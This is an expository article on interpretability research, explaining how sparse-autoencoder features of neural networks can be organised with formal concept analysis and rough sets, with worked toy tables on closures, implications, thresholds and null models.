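# Organizing a neural network's learned features with concept lattices and rough sets

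## Learned features and why researchers try to arrange them

A neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots and image classifiers, turns each input into long lists of numbers and computes its answer from them. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent, and much of their work relies on learned features. A feature is a unit of a dictionary that researchers train separately from the network. Each feature is active on some inputs and inactive on the rest. For example, one may respond to words that begin with "s" and another to text in Korean. These dictionaries hold thousands to millions of features, in no particular order. Researchers can organize the features with formal concept analysis and rough set theory, two mathematical tools from the early 1980s, by comparing the sets of inputs on which the features are active.

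### From neurons to directions

A neural network has layers, each made of many small units called neurons. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and outputs one number, its activation. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every layer it holds a separate list of numbers for each token. A list of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, so researchers treat each list as a vector in what they call activation space.

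The natural first step is to ask what each neuron responds to, but in language models the answers have often made little sense. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) describes a neuron that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using tiny networks with only two dimensions for five made-up properties. When the properties were present in most inputs, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each property was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions.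 At 90%, it represented all five, arranged like the points of a pentagon.

Rarity helps because overlapping directions cause confusion only when several concepts are present together. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colours. Red, green and blue are three arrows of length one in a plane, 120 degrees apart, with red pointing along the first axis. A dark red, made of one third red and nothing else, lands on the point (1/3, 0). So does a salmon pink made of full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue, because equal amounts of all three cancel out. Anyone who sees only the point cannot tell the two apart. Allowing at most two of the three colours at once removes the ambiguity, but it also rules out salmon and white.

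Ivanitskiy and colleagues also prove that when n concepts are represented in d dimensions and occur at random, one simple computation recovers exactly which concepts are present, with high probability, as long as the expected number present is at most on the order of d/log n. A guarantee for every possible combination of concepts holds only up to the order of the square root of d, even when the directions are spread as evenly as possible. Formal concept analysis uses only the record of which concepts are present, so errors in that record carry over into its results.

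All of this presupposes that concepts correspond to directions in the first place. That assumption is the linear representation hypothesis. In its common form each concept i has a direction wᵢ, and the activation vector is a weighted sum of the directions of the concepts present:

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …

where xᵢ is the strength of concept i. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words: the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lies close to "queen". As a claim about every concept the hypothesis is probably wrong. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence and judges the strong version "almost certainly false" for today's language models, while granting that directions approximate some concepts well. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adds that such a claim is well defined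 only for a particular model, a particular place in it, a particular definition of the concept and a particular set of test data. The same restriction applies to any ordering of features built on top.

In the autumn of 2026 several researchers questioned whether interpreting a network requires learned features. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for the polysemantic neurons of a classic image network. From a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or the negative side of one neuron's activation) have one main job. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found one dominant role for most neurons in a related model, though some were genuinely polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for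 Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. A reply by inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured 23 open models. The share of neurons needed for each token fell with model size, but the number needed rose, about twentyfold from the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest. The dispute is more about which units to arrange than whether to arrange them, since a list of legible neurons would still be long.

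### How a sparse autoencoder produces features

Learned features usually come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite activation vectors as a sum of a few features drawn from a large dictionary. It has two halves. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes a score for every feature, then an activation function turns the scores z into feature activations a:

z = E(x − p) + b, a = act(z)

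The decoder rebuilds the vector from the features:

x̂ = Da + c

Here p, b and c are learned offsets. The matrix E has one row per feature, and the matrix D has one column per feature, which is the direction the feature contributes when active. Training adjusts all of these so that x̂ is close to x while few entries of a are nonzero.

The two common versions differ in how they select active features. A ReLU autoencoder keeps every positive score and sets the rest to zero, so aᵢ = max(zᵢ, 0). Its training loss is ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁, the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activation, and a larger λ leaves fewer features active. A Top-K autoencoder keeps only the k largest scores and needs no penalty. Suppose four features score 0.9, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.3. The first three are active under ReLU, but only the first two are active under Top-K with k = 2. If the third feature scored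 0.5 instead of 0.1, it would replace the second under Top-K, while under ReLU the second would stay active because its own score is still positive.

The average number of features active on one input is called L0. A researcher training a ReLU autoencoder has to adjust λ to reach the desired L0, whereas k sets it more or less directly. The value of L0 affects what the features pick out. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested first-letter features in *A is for Absorption*. Features from dictionaries with a low L0 tended to miss many of the words they should have caught, while those from dictionaries with a high L0 fired on many words they should have ignored.

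In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. Only 7% of the features were dead, meaning that they had stopped activating. But when the researchers replaced the original activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute. The reconstruction was therefore far from complete, and any order found among a dictionary's features applies only to the parts of the activations that the dictionary captured.

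Researchers cannot tell what a feature means from its direction alone. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that, in practice, researchers interpret a feature from the examples that activate it, which means treating the feature as a set of inputs. One set can contain another, overlap with it or share no members with it, and both tools discussed below start from these relations.

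### What goes wrong with a flat list

A dictionary of 16,000 features, a common size for a small model, contains about 128 million pairs of features. If 50 features are active on each input, there are more than 10¹⁴⁵ possible combinations. Even reading through the list of features is of little use, because it doesn't show which ones belong together. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) adds that anyone who wants to steer a model, or change its behaviour by turning concepts up or down, has to find and adjust many scattered features at once.

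The list also depends on the size of the dictionary. In a bigger dictionary, a feature often splits into narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. For example, "math" may be replaced by "algebra" and "geometry". In a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, Chanin and colleagues found one feature that was active on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another that was active on tokens starting with a capital "L". Splitting does little harm by itself, since a reader can still recognize the narrower features and may sometimes prefer them separate.

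Feature absorption is a more damaging problem, in which a general feature fails to fire on inputs where a more specific feature fires instead. In another dictionary for the same model, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that looked like a detector for words starting with "s". It was active on most such tokens but not on "short", where a feature for that specific word fired instead. To see where the first-letter information had gone, they switched features off one at a time and measured how strongly the model still preferred the correct letter. Switching off the "short" feature had by far the largest effect. When they removed the "starts with s" component from that feature's direction and repeated the test, the effect almost vanished, which showed that the "short" feature had been carrying the first-letter information.

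The training objective causes absorption. Every "short" token starts with "s", so an ideal dictionary would activate two features on it. But a single feature that combines both directions reconstructs the vector equally well and incurs a smaller sparsity penalty. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial concepts and a dictionary of four features. When the concepts occurred independently, the dictionary recovered all four. When concept 1 could occur only with concept 0, the feature for concept 0 stopped activating whenever concept 1 was present, so the two features shared no inputs even though concept 1 implied concept 0. The researchers found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model dictionaries they tested, and their results suggest that changing a dictionary's size or sparsity would not eliminate it. These missing activations will affect any method that orders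 features by whether one feature's set of inputs contains another's.

### Trees, graphs, orders and lattices

A collection of sports photographs can contain three groups: photographs of tennis, photographs with a racket, and photographs with a tennis racket. The third group lies inside both of the others. Neither of the first two contains the other, because a squash player also holds a racket and a tennis photograph may show only the net.

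In a tree, each item has only one parent, so "tennis racket" can go under "tennis" or "racket" but not both. A directed acyclic graph, in which items are connected by arrows that never lead back to their starting point, can include both links. Grandien and colleagues choose this form for feature hierarchies because it permits several parents.

The arrows define a partial order, which specifies for any two items whether one is below the other. Some pairs, such as "tennis" and "racket", are unranked. A partial order has three rules: every item counts as below itself, two different items are never each below the other, and anything below an item is also below everything above that item. Different graphs can give the same partial order. For example, adding an arrow from "sport" directly to "tennis racket" doesn't change the order, because the arrows through "tennis" already imply that relation.

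A lattice is a partial order in which any two items have a meet and a join. The meet is the most general item below both, and the join is the most specific item above both. For "tennis" and "racket", the meet is "tennis racket" and the join is "sport". Suppose we replace "tennis racket" with "wooden tennis racket" and "graphite tennis racket". Both are below "tennis" and "racket", but neither is more general than the other, so there is no meet. The result is still a partial order but not a lattice. To make it a lattice again, we have to put "tennis racket" back and add an empty group at the bottom for rackets that are both wooden and graphite. The main attraction of lattices for learned features is that they include a place for a combination even when no single feature in the dictionary represents it. This is also the main worry, because there are so many combinations.

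### Two tools from 1982

The mathematician Rudolf Wille introduced formal concept analysis in his 1982 paper *Restructuring Lattice Theory*. The method starts from a yes-or-no table with objects as rows and attributes as columns. The rows could be tokens and the columns features, for instance, with a mark wherever a feature is active on a token. For each set of attributes, the method finds all the objects that have them. Each such group of objects, paired with all the attributes its members share, is a formal concept, and the formal concepts always form a lattice. Researchers therefore don't have to decide by hand which feature is the parent of which. They do have to decide how to build the table, above all which inputs to include and how strongly a feature must fire to count as active.

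The Polish computer scientist Zdzisław Pawlak introduced rough sets in *Rough Sets*, published in the same year. A rough set approximates a category that the available attributes cannot define exactly. Suppose the category is "words that start with s" and the dictionary has only two relevant features, the leaky "starts with s" feature and one for "short". The first is active on "sun" and "sand", the second on "short", and neither on "skill" or "table". Tokens with the same pattern of features are indistinguishable, so "sun" and "sand" form one group, "short" another, and "skill" and "table" a third. The first two groups lie wholly inside the category and form its lower approximation, the inputs that certainly belong. Adding the third group, which is mixed, gives the upper approximation, the inputs that possibly belong. The mixed group is the boundary region, and its size measures how much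 the features leave undecided.

Ideally, a description of how learned features combine would be principled, scalable and true to the model. Concept lattices and rough sets start well on the first criterion, because the table fully determines the result. Scaling them is harder, because the number of formal concepts can grow exponentially with the size of the table. Staying true to the model is hardest, because an order among sets of inputs may reflect the choice of texts or the quirks of the autoencoder as much as anything the network computes. Expectations of a full account have also become more modest. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team, which long aimed to understand a network's mechanisms completely, now gives more weight to work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. An incomplete description of how features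 combine could still be useful, provided its user can tell which parts of the order come from the network.

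## How a yes-or-no table becomes a concept lattice

The mathematical name for the yes-or-no table behind a concept lattice is a formal context, written (G, M, I). G is the set of objects, M is the set of attributes, and I is the set of pairs (g, m) for which object g has attribute m. Zhang and colleagues give a toy context with eight tokens as objects and four features as attributes, where a cross means that the feature is active on the token:

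| Token | In C? | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | yes | × | × | | |
| t2 | yes | × | × | × | |
| t3 | yes | × | × | × | |
| t4 | yes | × | × | × | |
| t5 | yes | × | | × | × |
| t6 | no | × | × | | × |
| t7 | no | × | | | × |
| t8 | no | × | | | |

C is a human concept, say "tokens that begin with s". It is not one of the attributes, and the lattice depends only on the crosses. The column for C is for checking how well the four features can describe a category people already have a name for.

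### Formal concepts

Two operations, the derivation operators, lead back and forth between objects and attributes. For a set of objects A, the set A′ holds the attributes that all of them share. For a set of attributes B, the set B′ holds the objects that have all of them:

A′ = {m ∈ M : (g, m) ∈ I for every g ∈ A}

B′ = {g ∈ G : (g, m) ∈ I for every m ∈ B}

For example, {t5}′ is {a, c, d}. Adding t6, which lacks c, leaves {t5, t6}′ = {a, d}. In the other direction, {a, d}′ is {t5, t6, t7}, the tokens that have both features. Adding tokens to a set can shrink the list of features they share but never enlarge it, and the same is true of adding features to a list and the tokens that have them all. All eight tokens fit an empty list of features, since it rules none of them out.

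The two operators form what mathematicians call a Galois connection:

A ⊆ B′ exactly when B ⊆ A′

Both sides mean the same thing, namely that every object in A has every attribute in B.

Applying one operator and then the other to a set of objects A gives its closure, written A′′. The closure is the smallest set that contains A and consists of all the objects that share some list of attributes. The closure of {t5, t6} is {t5, t6, t7}, because t7 also has both of the features that t5 and t6 share. A closure always contains the original set, adding objects to a set never removes any from its closure, and taking the closure again changes nothing.

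A formal concept is a pair (A, B) with A′ = B and B′ = A, where A is called the extent and B the intent. In the table, after reordering rows and columns, a formal concept is a block of crosses that can't be enlarged by adding another row or column. In *Introduction to Formal Concept Analysis and Its Applications in Information Retrieval*, Ignatov (2017) traces the idea of a concept as an extent paired with an intent to the Port-Royal *Logic* of 1662.

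The simplest way to find all formal concepts is to take every subset B of the attributes and compute the pair (B′, B′′). Four features have sixteen subsets, but a is active on every token, so including it or leaving it out makes no difference. That leaves the eight combinations of b, c and d, and each gives a different extent:

| Extent | Intent |
|---|---|
| all eight tokens | a |
| t1, t2, t3, t4, t6 | a, b |
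| t2, t3, t4, t5 | a, c |
| t5, t6, t7 | a, d |
| t2, t3, t4 | a, b, c |
| t6 | a, b, d |
| t5 | a, c, d |
| no tokens | a, b, c, d |

### The order and the basic theorem

One formal concept lies below another when its extent is contained in the other's extent. Its intent then contains the other's intent, since every feature shared by the larger group is also shared by the smaller group within it.

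In the example, the concept with all eight tokens is at the top. The concepts of b, c and d are side by side directly below it. On the next level, {t2, t3, t4} is below b and c, {t6} is below b and d, and {t5} is below c and d. The empty concept is at the bottom. With a line for each direct step, the diagram looks like a cube standing on one corner.

The diagram preserves the whole table. Each feature's name goes at the highest concept whose intent includes it, and each token's name goes at the lowest concept whose extent includes it. A token has a feature exactly when an upward path, possibly of length zero, leads from the token's name to the feature's. For instance, t1 goes next to b, and a path leads up from there to a but not to c or d.

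Some features can be deleted without changing the shape of the lattice. *Ordered Sets for Data Analysis* (2019), a textbook, shows this for a feature that every object has, such as *a*. The same holds for a feature that is active exactly where several others are active together, because the lattice already has a concept for that combination.

The meet and join of two formal concepts follow directly from the operators:

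(A₁, B₁) ∧ (A₂, B₂) = (A₁ ∩ A₂, (B₁ ∪ B₂)′′)

(A₁, B₁) ∨ (A₂, B₂) = ((A₁ ∪ A₂)′′, B₁ ∩ B₂)

The meet of two concepts contains the tokens that their extents share. For b and c these are t2, t3 and t4. The join contains every token that has all the features their intents share. For {t5} and {t6} the shared features are a and d, so the join is {t5, t6, t7}. It includes t7, which is in neither extent, because every list of features that fits both t5 and t6 also fits t7. A join can therefore be larger than the union of the two extents. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, describes the join as the most specific region that covers both concepts, but writes it as the union of their regions.

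The basic theorem of concept lattices guarantees that meets and joins always exist. Given two concepts (A₁, B₁) and (A₂, B₂), an object lies in both A₁ and A₂ exactly when it has every attribute in B₁ and B₂. The overlap of the two extents is therefore the set of objects that share a list of attributes, which makes it an extent too. It is the extent of the meet. The extent of the join is the overlap of all extents that contain both A₁ and A₂. There is always at least one, the set of all objects. This overlap is again an extent, and it is the smallest that contains both. The same argument works for any number of concepts, so the concepts form a complete lattice.

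Conversely, every complete lattice is, up to renaming, the concept lattice of some table. One such table has the lattice's elements as both its rows and its columns, with a cross wherever the row's element is below or equal to the column's. Ignatov concludes that concept lattices have no properties that set them apart from other complete lattices.

### The closure of a human concept

The human concept C consists of tokens t1 to t5. Feature b is inactive on t5, c is inactive on t1, and d is active on only one of the five. Only feature a is active on all of C, but it is also active on every other token, so the closure of C is all eight tokens. The features carry information about C, since c is active on four of its five tokens and no others. The closure doesn't reflect this information because it depends only on features active on every token in C.

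A single cross in the table can change a closure considerably. If b were also active on t5, the closure of C would shrink from eight tokens to six. Feature absorption removes this kind of cross.

Zhang and colleagues designed the toy table to illustrate a looser rule, which counts a feature as covering C if it is active on at least 70% of C. Under this rule a, b and c all cover C, with 100%, 80% and 80%. But all three are active together only on t2, t3 and t4, which make up 60% of C. The result therefore omits two of C's five tokens, whereas an exact closure always contains the set it started from. Relaxed inclusion can also fail to be an order, because it is not always transitive. If 70% of one feature's tokens lie inside a second feature, and 70% of the second feature's tokens lie inside a third, the first and third may have no tokens in common.

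### Implications between features

A concept lattice also determines which attributes always come with which others. An implication A → B holds in a context when every object with all the attributes in A also has all those in B. In terms of the operators, this means A′ ⊆ B′, or equivalently B ⊆ A′′. An object that lacks an attribute in A cannot violate the implication. *Rational Inference in Formal Concept Analysis* (2025) defines when any set of attributes satisfies an implication, and a context satisfies the implication when the attribute set of each of its objects does.

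In the eight-token table, b, c and d combine freely, so the only informative implication is ∅ → {a}, which means that every token activates a. If t5 had not been in the sample, the only tokens with c would be t2, t3 and t4. All three have b, so {c} → {b} would hold. But three tokens are weak evidence that c is a special case of b. Three tokens picked at random from the remaining seven would all have b with a probability of 10/35, or about 29%.

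Published examples often rest on just as little evidence. *FCA using the Concept Explorer in 2024* (2024), a guide to a program for drawing concept lattices, includes the implication that every medium-sized planet has a moon and is far from the sun, which is supported by two planets. In Ignatov's table of five students, the exam mark determines gender, meaning that students with equal marks have the same gender. Ignatov calls this rule a "pure coincidence". Only two of the students have equal marks, and both are women.

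Even a small table can satisfy a great many implications, most of which follow from a few others. Three rules, known as Armstrong's rules, are enough to derive them:

- Every set of attributes implies itself.
- An implication stays valid when its premise grows.
- If X → Y and Y ∪ Z → W hold, then so does X ∪ Z → W.

In 1986, Jean-Luc Guigues and Vincent Duquenne described the smallest set of implications from which all the others follow, now called the Duquenne–Guigues basis. Its premises are the pseudo-intents. A pseudo-intent is a set of attributes P that is not closed but contains the closure of every smaller pseudo-intent inside it. Each pseudo-intent contributes the implication P → P′′ \ P, whose conclusion contains the attributes in the closure P′′ that are not in P.

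Ignatov works through an example with four shapes: an equilateral triangle, a right-angled triangle, a rectangle and a square. The attributes are having three vertices, having four vertices, having a right angle and being equilateral. The basis has three implications:

- A shape with four vertices has a right angle.
- An equilateral shape with a right angle has four vertices.
- A shape with three vertices, four vertices and a right angle is equilateral.

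A program outputs these implications in the same form, but they hold for different reasons. Four vertices imply a right angle only because the table has no slanted parallelogram. The implication about equilateral shapes is true of all triangles and quadrilaterals. The last one holds because no shape has both three and four vertices, and formal concept analysis can record an impossible combination only by letting it imply every other attribute. A basis is also not always short. *Knowledge Cores in Large Formal Contexts* (2020) notes that the number of pseudo-intents can grow exponentially with the size of the context.

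An implication between learned features can show several kinds of relation. If a feature for "short" implies a feature for "starts with s", the narrower feature is nested in the broader one. If two features imply each other, they are active on the same inputs in the sample, so one of them is redundant there. If two features together imply every feature in the dictionary, they are most likely never active together. None of these relations shows that one feature causes another to fire, because the two may just occur together in the texts.

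Zhang and colleagues propose using implications to detect absorption. When researchers have labelled a feature "starts with s", features for particular s-words should imply it. If the feature for "short" does not, the labelled feature does not cover every word its label describes. This failure breaks no valid implication in strict logic, because a feature active on all words starting with "s" would have to be active on "short".

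A single exception makes an exact implication false. In the full table, three of the four tokens with c also have b, so {c} → {b} fails even though it is right 75% of the time. Data mining uses association rules, which may have exceptions. In *On Interpretability and Similarity in Concept-Based Machine Learning*, Kwuida and Ignatov (2021) describe these rules as partial implications and note that the closed itemsets of data mining are the intents of formal concepts. Association rules suit noisy activations better, but unlike exact implications, they do not determine the lattice.

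### Attribute exploration

Attribute exploration tests whether implications hold beyond the objects in the table. A program finds an implication that holds in the current table, and an expert either accepts it as true in general or supplies a counterexample, which becomes a new row. If t5 were missing from the toy table, the program would output the implication that every token with c also has b. The expert would then rule it out by adding t5.

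If the attributes are fixed at the start and the expert is always right, the process ends with a complete basis for the whole domain. Both conditions are hard to meet. In *Verifiable Knowledge Expansion through Retrieval-Grounded Formal Concept Analysis*, Yang and Lee (2026) tried small language models as the expert. The objects were rare diseases with ataxia, a loss of coordination, and the attributes were symptoms such as tremor. The program started with ten symptoms and added more over twenty rounds. For each proposed implication, the language model used short descriptions of the diseases to look for a counterexample among up to ten candidates. If it found none, it accepted the implication.

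Yang and Lee compared the results with a reference table of 122 diseases and 160 symptoms, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect match. The individual crosses scored between 0.29 and 0.52, and the implications between 0.22 and 0.30. Yang and Lee say the implications scored lower because one missing or extra cross can affect several of them.

Researchers can determine the crosses for learned features by running the network, so they don't need a language model to guess them. Searching for counterexamples is harder. If a researcher runs a million more tokens and finds none with c but without b, that is good evidence that c implies b on similar text, but it doesn't prove that the implication holds for every possible input.

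### What intents cannot express

An intent is a list of features joined by "and". It has no "or" and no "not", which limits which groups of tokens can appear in the lattice. For example, the tokens with b but without d are t1 to t4, and this group is not an extent because any list of features that fits all four also fits t6.

Describing the concept C requires both "or" and "not". C consists of exactly the tokens that have c, or have b but not d. Adding only "or" isn't enough, because t6 has every feature that t1 has, so any description without "not" that includes t1, which is in C, also includes t6, which is outside it. The table contains six different patterns of crosses, since t2, t3 and t4 are alike. Together, "and", "or" and "not" can therefore define 2⁶ = 64 different groups of tokens, of which only eight are extents. Rough sets, which *A General Theory of Concept Lattice (I)* (2019)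 defines on the same kind of table, also take absent features into account and can describe C exactly here.

A simple way to add negation is to give every feature a second column with a cross wherever the feature is inactive. The group t1 to t4 then becomes an extent with the intent "a, b, not d", and the number of formal concepts rises from eight to twenty. C is still not an extent, because its tokens have no absent feature in common, so its closure remains the whole table. The extra columns also make the table far denser. With 50 active features out of 16,000, each token would gain 15,950 crosses, most for uninformative facts such as a word not being Korean.

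In *Formal Concept Analysis with Three Types of Negation*, Pan (2026) distinguishes three ways of negating an attribute. The contradictory negation of "positive integer" is "non-positive integer", which covers everything else. The opposite negation is "negative integer", and the intermediary negation is zero, which lies between the two opposites. Pan redefines formal contexts, derivation operators, concepts and implications to allow all three kinds, with degrees of membership between 0 and 1.

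This richer scheme suits attributes with two poles, such as day and night with dusk in between. A standard sparse autoencoder feature has no opposite pole because its activation is never negative, so plain absence is the only negation that clearly applies. A neuron whose activation can be positive or negative would be a more natural candidate. Pan's paper is about logic, and it is still unclear whether the scheme is useful for describing networks.

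Another way around the limit is to use negative examples. Kwuida and Ignatov describe a method that finds positive hypotheses, which are intents of the positive examples that no negative example fits. In one of their examples, with four people who are good credit risks and four who are bad ones, the minimal positive hypotheses are a high salary and the combination of being female, middle-aged, highly educated and on an average salary. Several hypotheses together can express "or", and the negative examples partly serve as "not".

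With C as the positive class, the method finds one minimal positive hypothesis in the toy table, {a, c}. This hypothesis correctly picks out t2 to t5 but leaves t1 undecided, because t1's features, a and b, also occur together on t6.

The lack of "not" may matter less for learned features than the toy table suggests. Zhang and colleagues examined 120 pairs of features from Gemma-2-2B that were active together at least five times as often as chance. They had a language model write a short rule for the tokens where both features were active, and separate rules for the tokens where only one was. The rules fitted the shared tokens well for 31% of the pairs, but fitted the tokens with only one active feature well for just 1–4%. This suggests that "A and B" is more often a meaningful group than "A but not B", though choosing pairs that are often active together favours "A and B".

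### A random table has a lattice too

The proof of the basic theorem does not depend on where the crosses come from, so every yes-or-no table has a concept lattice, whether its columns are features of a trained network, features of an untrained one or the results of coin tosses. The fact that a network's features form a lattice is therefore not evidence about the network.

Shuffling the crosses within columns of the toy table can still produce convincing results. One shuffle keeps the number of crosses in each column but puts b on t1, t3, t5, t6 and t8, c on t2, t3, t6 and t7, and d on t1, t4 and t6. The new table has seven formal concepts in a proper lattice. Every token with both c and d now also has b, which was not true in the original table, but t6 is the only such token. An interpreter who saw only this table might look for a reason why c and d together require b.

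Xiong represents each attribute in a language model as a direction with a threshold, and counts an object as having the attribute when the model's confidence exceeds a chosen level. Xiong proves that the resulting concepts form a complete lattice at every confidence level. This follows from the basic theorem, which holds for any yes-or-no table, so it would also be true of directions picked at random. Evidence for the hypothesis therefore has to come from testing whether the lattice has the right content.

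Random tables can help with such tests by showing what chance alone produces. Ecologists and graph theorists call such a random comparison a null model, and *Formal Context Generation using Dirichlet Distributions* (2018) proposes using null models in formal concept analysis too. Having many concepts or implications does not in itself show that a table is meaningful. *On formal concepts of random formal contexts* (2021) proves that the average number of concepts in a simple kind of random table grows faster than any polynomial. *Average Size of Implicational Bases* (2018) discusses the Stegosaurus phenomenon, which is earlier researchers' name for a correlation they found in random tables between the number of pseudo-intents and the number of concepts.

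The choice of null model also matters because real features range from very rare to almost always active. Filling every cell at random with the same probability gives all features about the same frequency. Shuffling each column separately keeps each feature's frequency and removes only the relations between features. If, in the real table, one feature is active only when another is, but this rarely happens in shuffled tables, chance is an unlikely explanation.

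The order in a concept lattice need not reflect meaning. Zhang and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on twelve overlapping clusters of points in a plane. The clusters' labels had no hierarchy, so no cluster was a special case of another. Still, the closures of inner clusters covered 92–95% of their neighbours further out, while those of outer clusters covered 70–73% of their neighbours further in. A shuffled table would not reproduce this asymmetry, which the researchers attribute to the geometry of the features' activation regions.

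## Turning activations into a yes-or-no table

To build a formal context from a sparse autoencoder's numerical outputs, we have to convert them into yes-or-no entries. The choice of rows, columns and threshold can change the lattice, even when the network and the dictionary stay the same.

### Objects and attributes

The rows can be tokens, sentences, documents, images or whole classes. If one feature is active on "dog" and another on "horse", they may share no rows in a table of tokens, but in a table of sentences they share the row for "The dog chased the horse". A lattice built from sentences therefore also relates features that merely occur in the same sentence.

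The labels used to check the lattice also depend on what each row represents. Zhang and colleagues split Yelp reviews into sentences and gave each sentence the star rating of its review, so a complaint in a five-star review is labeled five stars.

If a row covers several tokens, the researcher also needs a rule for combining their activations. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) describes a rule from Gallifant and colleagues. They keep only the strongest few features on each token, add up each feature's activations over the text, and use 1 as the cutoff for a cross. Under this rule, a long text can get crosses more easily than a short one.

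The columns are usually the features of one dictionary. They could also be the network's own neurons, although a neuron whose positive and negative activations are both meaningful would need one column for each sign.

### Moving the threshold

In the following made-up example, one feature responds to animals and another to dogs:

| Token | "animal" | "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| poodle | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| beagle | 0.9 | 0.8 |
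| puppy | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| horse | 0.7 | 0 |
| sparrow | 0.6 | 0 |

Raising the threshold reverses the order of the two features:

| Cross if above | Tokens with "animal" | Tokens with "dog" | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all five | poodle, beagle, puppy | "dog" inside "animal" |
| 0.5 | beagle, puppy, horse, sparrow | poodle, beagle, puppy | neither inside the other |
| 0.75 | beagle, puppy | poodle, beagle, puppy | "animal" inside "dog" |

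The three tables have two, four and three formal concepts, respectively. Relaxed inclusion adds another threshold, the share of one feature's tokens that must also have the other feature. At the 0.5 cut, two of the three dog tokens also have "animal", so "dog" counts as inside "animal" if the required share is 60% but not if it is 70%.

Most researchers put the cut at zero. This has the advantage that it doesn't depend on a feature's scale. Doubling a feature's activations and halving its decoder direction leaves every reconstruction unchanged. It also leaves the crosses at zero unchanged, but not those at 0.5. (Many training procedures prevent such rescaling by fixing the length of the decoder directions.)

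The disadvantage of a cut at zero is that the faintest activation counts as much as the strongest. Quirke and colleagues show a feature from the small language model SmolLM2-135M that was active in the documentation strings of Python code across the top 70% of its activation range. Its weaker activations came from many unrelated contexts. A cut at zero would include all of these contexts in the feature's extent. A higher cut would remove the unrelated ones but could also remove correct crosses, like the one for "poodle" under "animal".

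Some dictionaries learn the cutoff during training. A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a threshold θ for each feature and outputs the score z if z is above θ, and zero otherwise. Quirke and colleagues trained features that could only be 0 or 1. They worked mainly with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a component's output from its input. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature, and the researchers measured how well the explanation predicted where the feature was active. By this measure, the binary features did at least as well as ordinary ones when all features had equal weight, but often did worse when frequently active features had more weight.

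Inserting the binary dictionaries into the model also harmed its predictions more than inserting ordinary ones did. One binary feature was active on over half of all tokens and had no recognizable meaning, whereas no ordinary feature was active on more than 10%. Quirke and colleagues suspect that training had moved the information normally held in weak activations into such features. If so, that information is still difficult to interpret after activations are made binary.

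*ISBC* (2026) applies the same idea to documents. A small network turns each document's embedding into a list of zeros and ones, from which it has to reconstruct the embedding. The researcher sets the length of the list and a target for the number of ones. The lists form a table of documents without a separate cutoff, although the two settings still affect the result.

### Alternatives to a single cut

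Conceptual scaling replaces a numerical column with several yes-or-no columns. In the example, "animal" could become "animal above 0", "animal above 0.5" and "animal above 0.75". In the resulting table, every token with "dog" has "animal" above 0, and every token with "animal" above 0.75 has "dog". No single cut could show both implications. The table also satisfies trivial implications, such as that every token with "animal" above 0.75 also has it above 0.5.

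Interordinal scaling avoids choosing the cuts by hand. For every value w that occurs in a column, it adds one yes-or-no column for "at most w" and another for "at least w". This preserves all the information, but a feature with 1,000 different activation values would need 2,000 columns, and a dictionary of 16,000 such features would need 32 million.

*Revisiting Numerical Pattern Mining with Formal Concept Analysis* (Kaytoue, Kuznetsov and Napoli, 2011) illustrates the redundancy that scaling creates, using a table with five objects and three numerical attributes. Scaling produces 20 yes-or-no columns, and a search finds 31,487 sets of these columns that occur together on some object, but the table allows only 360 different combinations of intervals. Many of the column sets are redundant because any value that is at most 5 is also at most 6.

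They recommend working with the intervals directly, using a pattern structure. It has three parts: a set of objects G, a set of descriptions D with an operation ⊓ that gives what two descriptions have in common, and a function δ that assigns each object its description. A description c is at least as general as d when c ⊓ d = c. For intervals, the operation is

[a, b] ⊓ [e, f] = [min(a, e), max(b, f)]

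With several numerical attributes, a description is a box, and ⊓ gives the smallest box that contains both original boxes. A pattern concept is a set of objects together with the smallest box around them, if no other object lies in that box. In the example, the box around "puppy" and "sparrow" runs from 0.6 to 1.0 for "animal" and from 0 to 0.9 for "dog". "Beagle" and "horse" also fall inside, so the closure of the pair has four tokens.

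The lattice is the same as with interordinal scaling, but the search avoids the redundant column sets. *Formal concept analysis for evaluating intrinsic dimension of a natural language* (2023) uses such intervals for language data and treats them as ranges of uncertainty.

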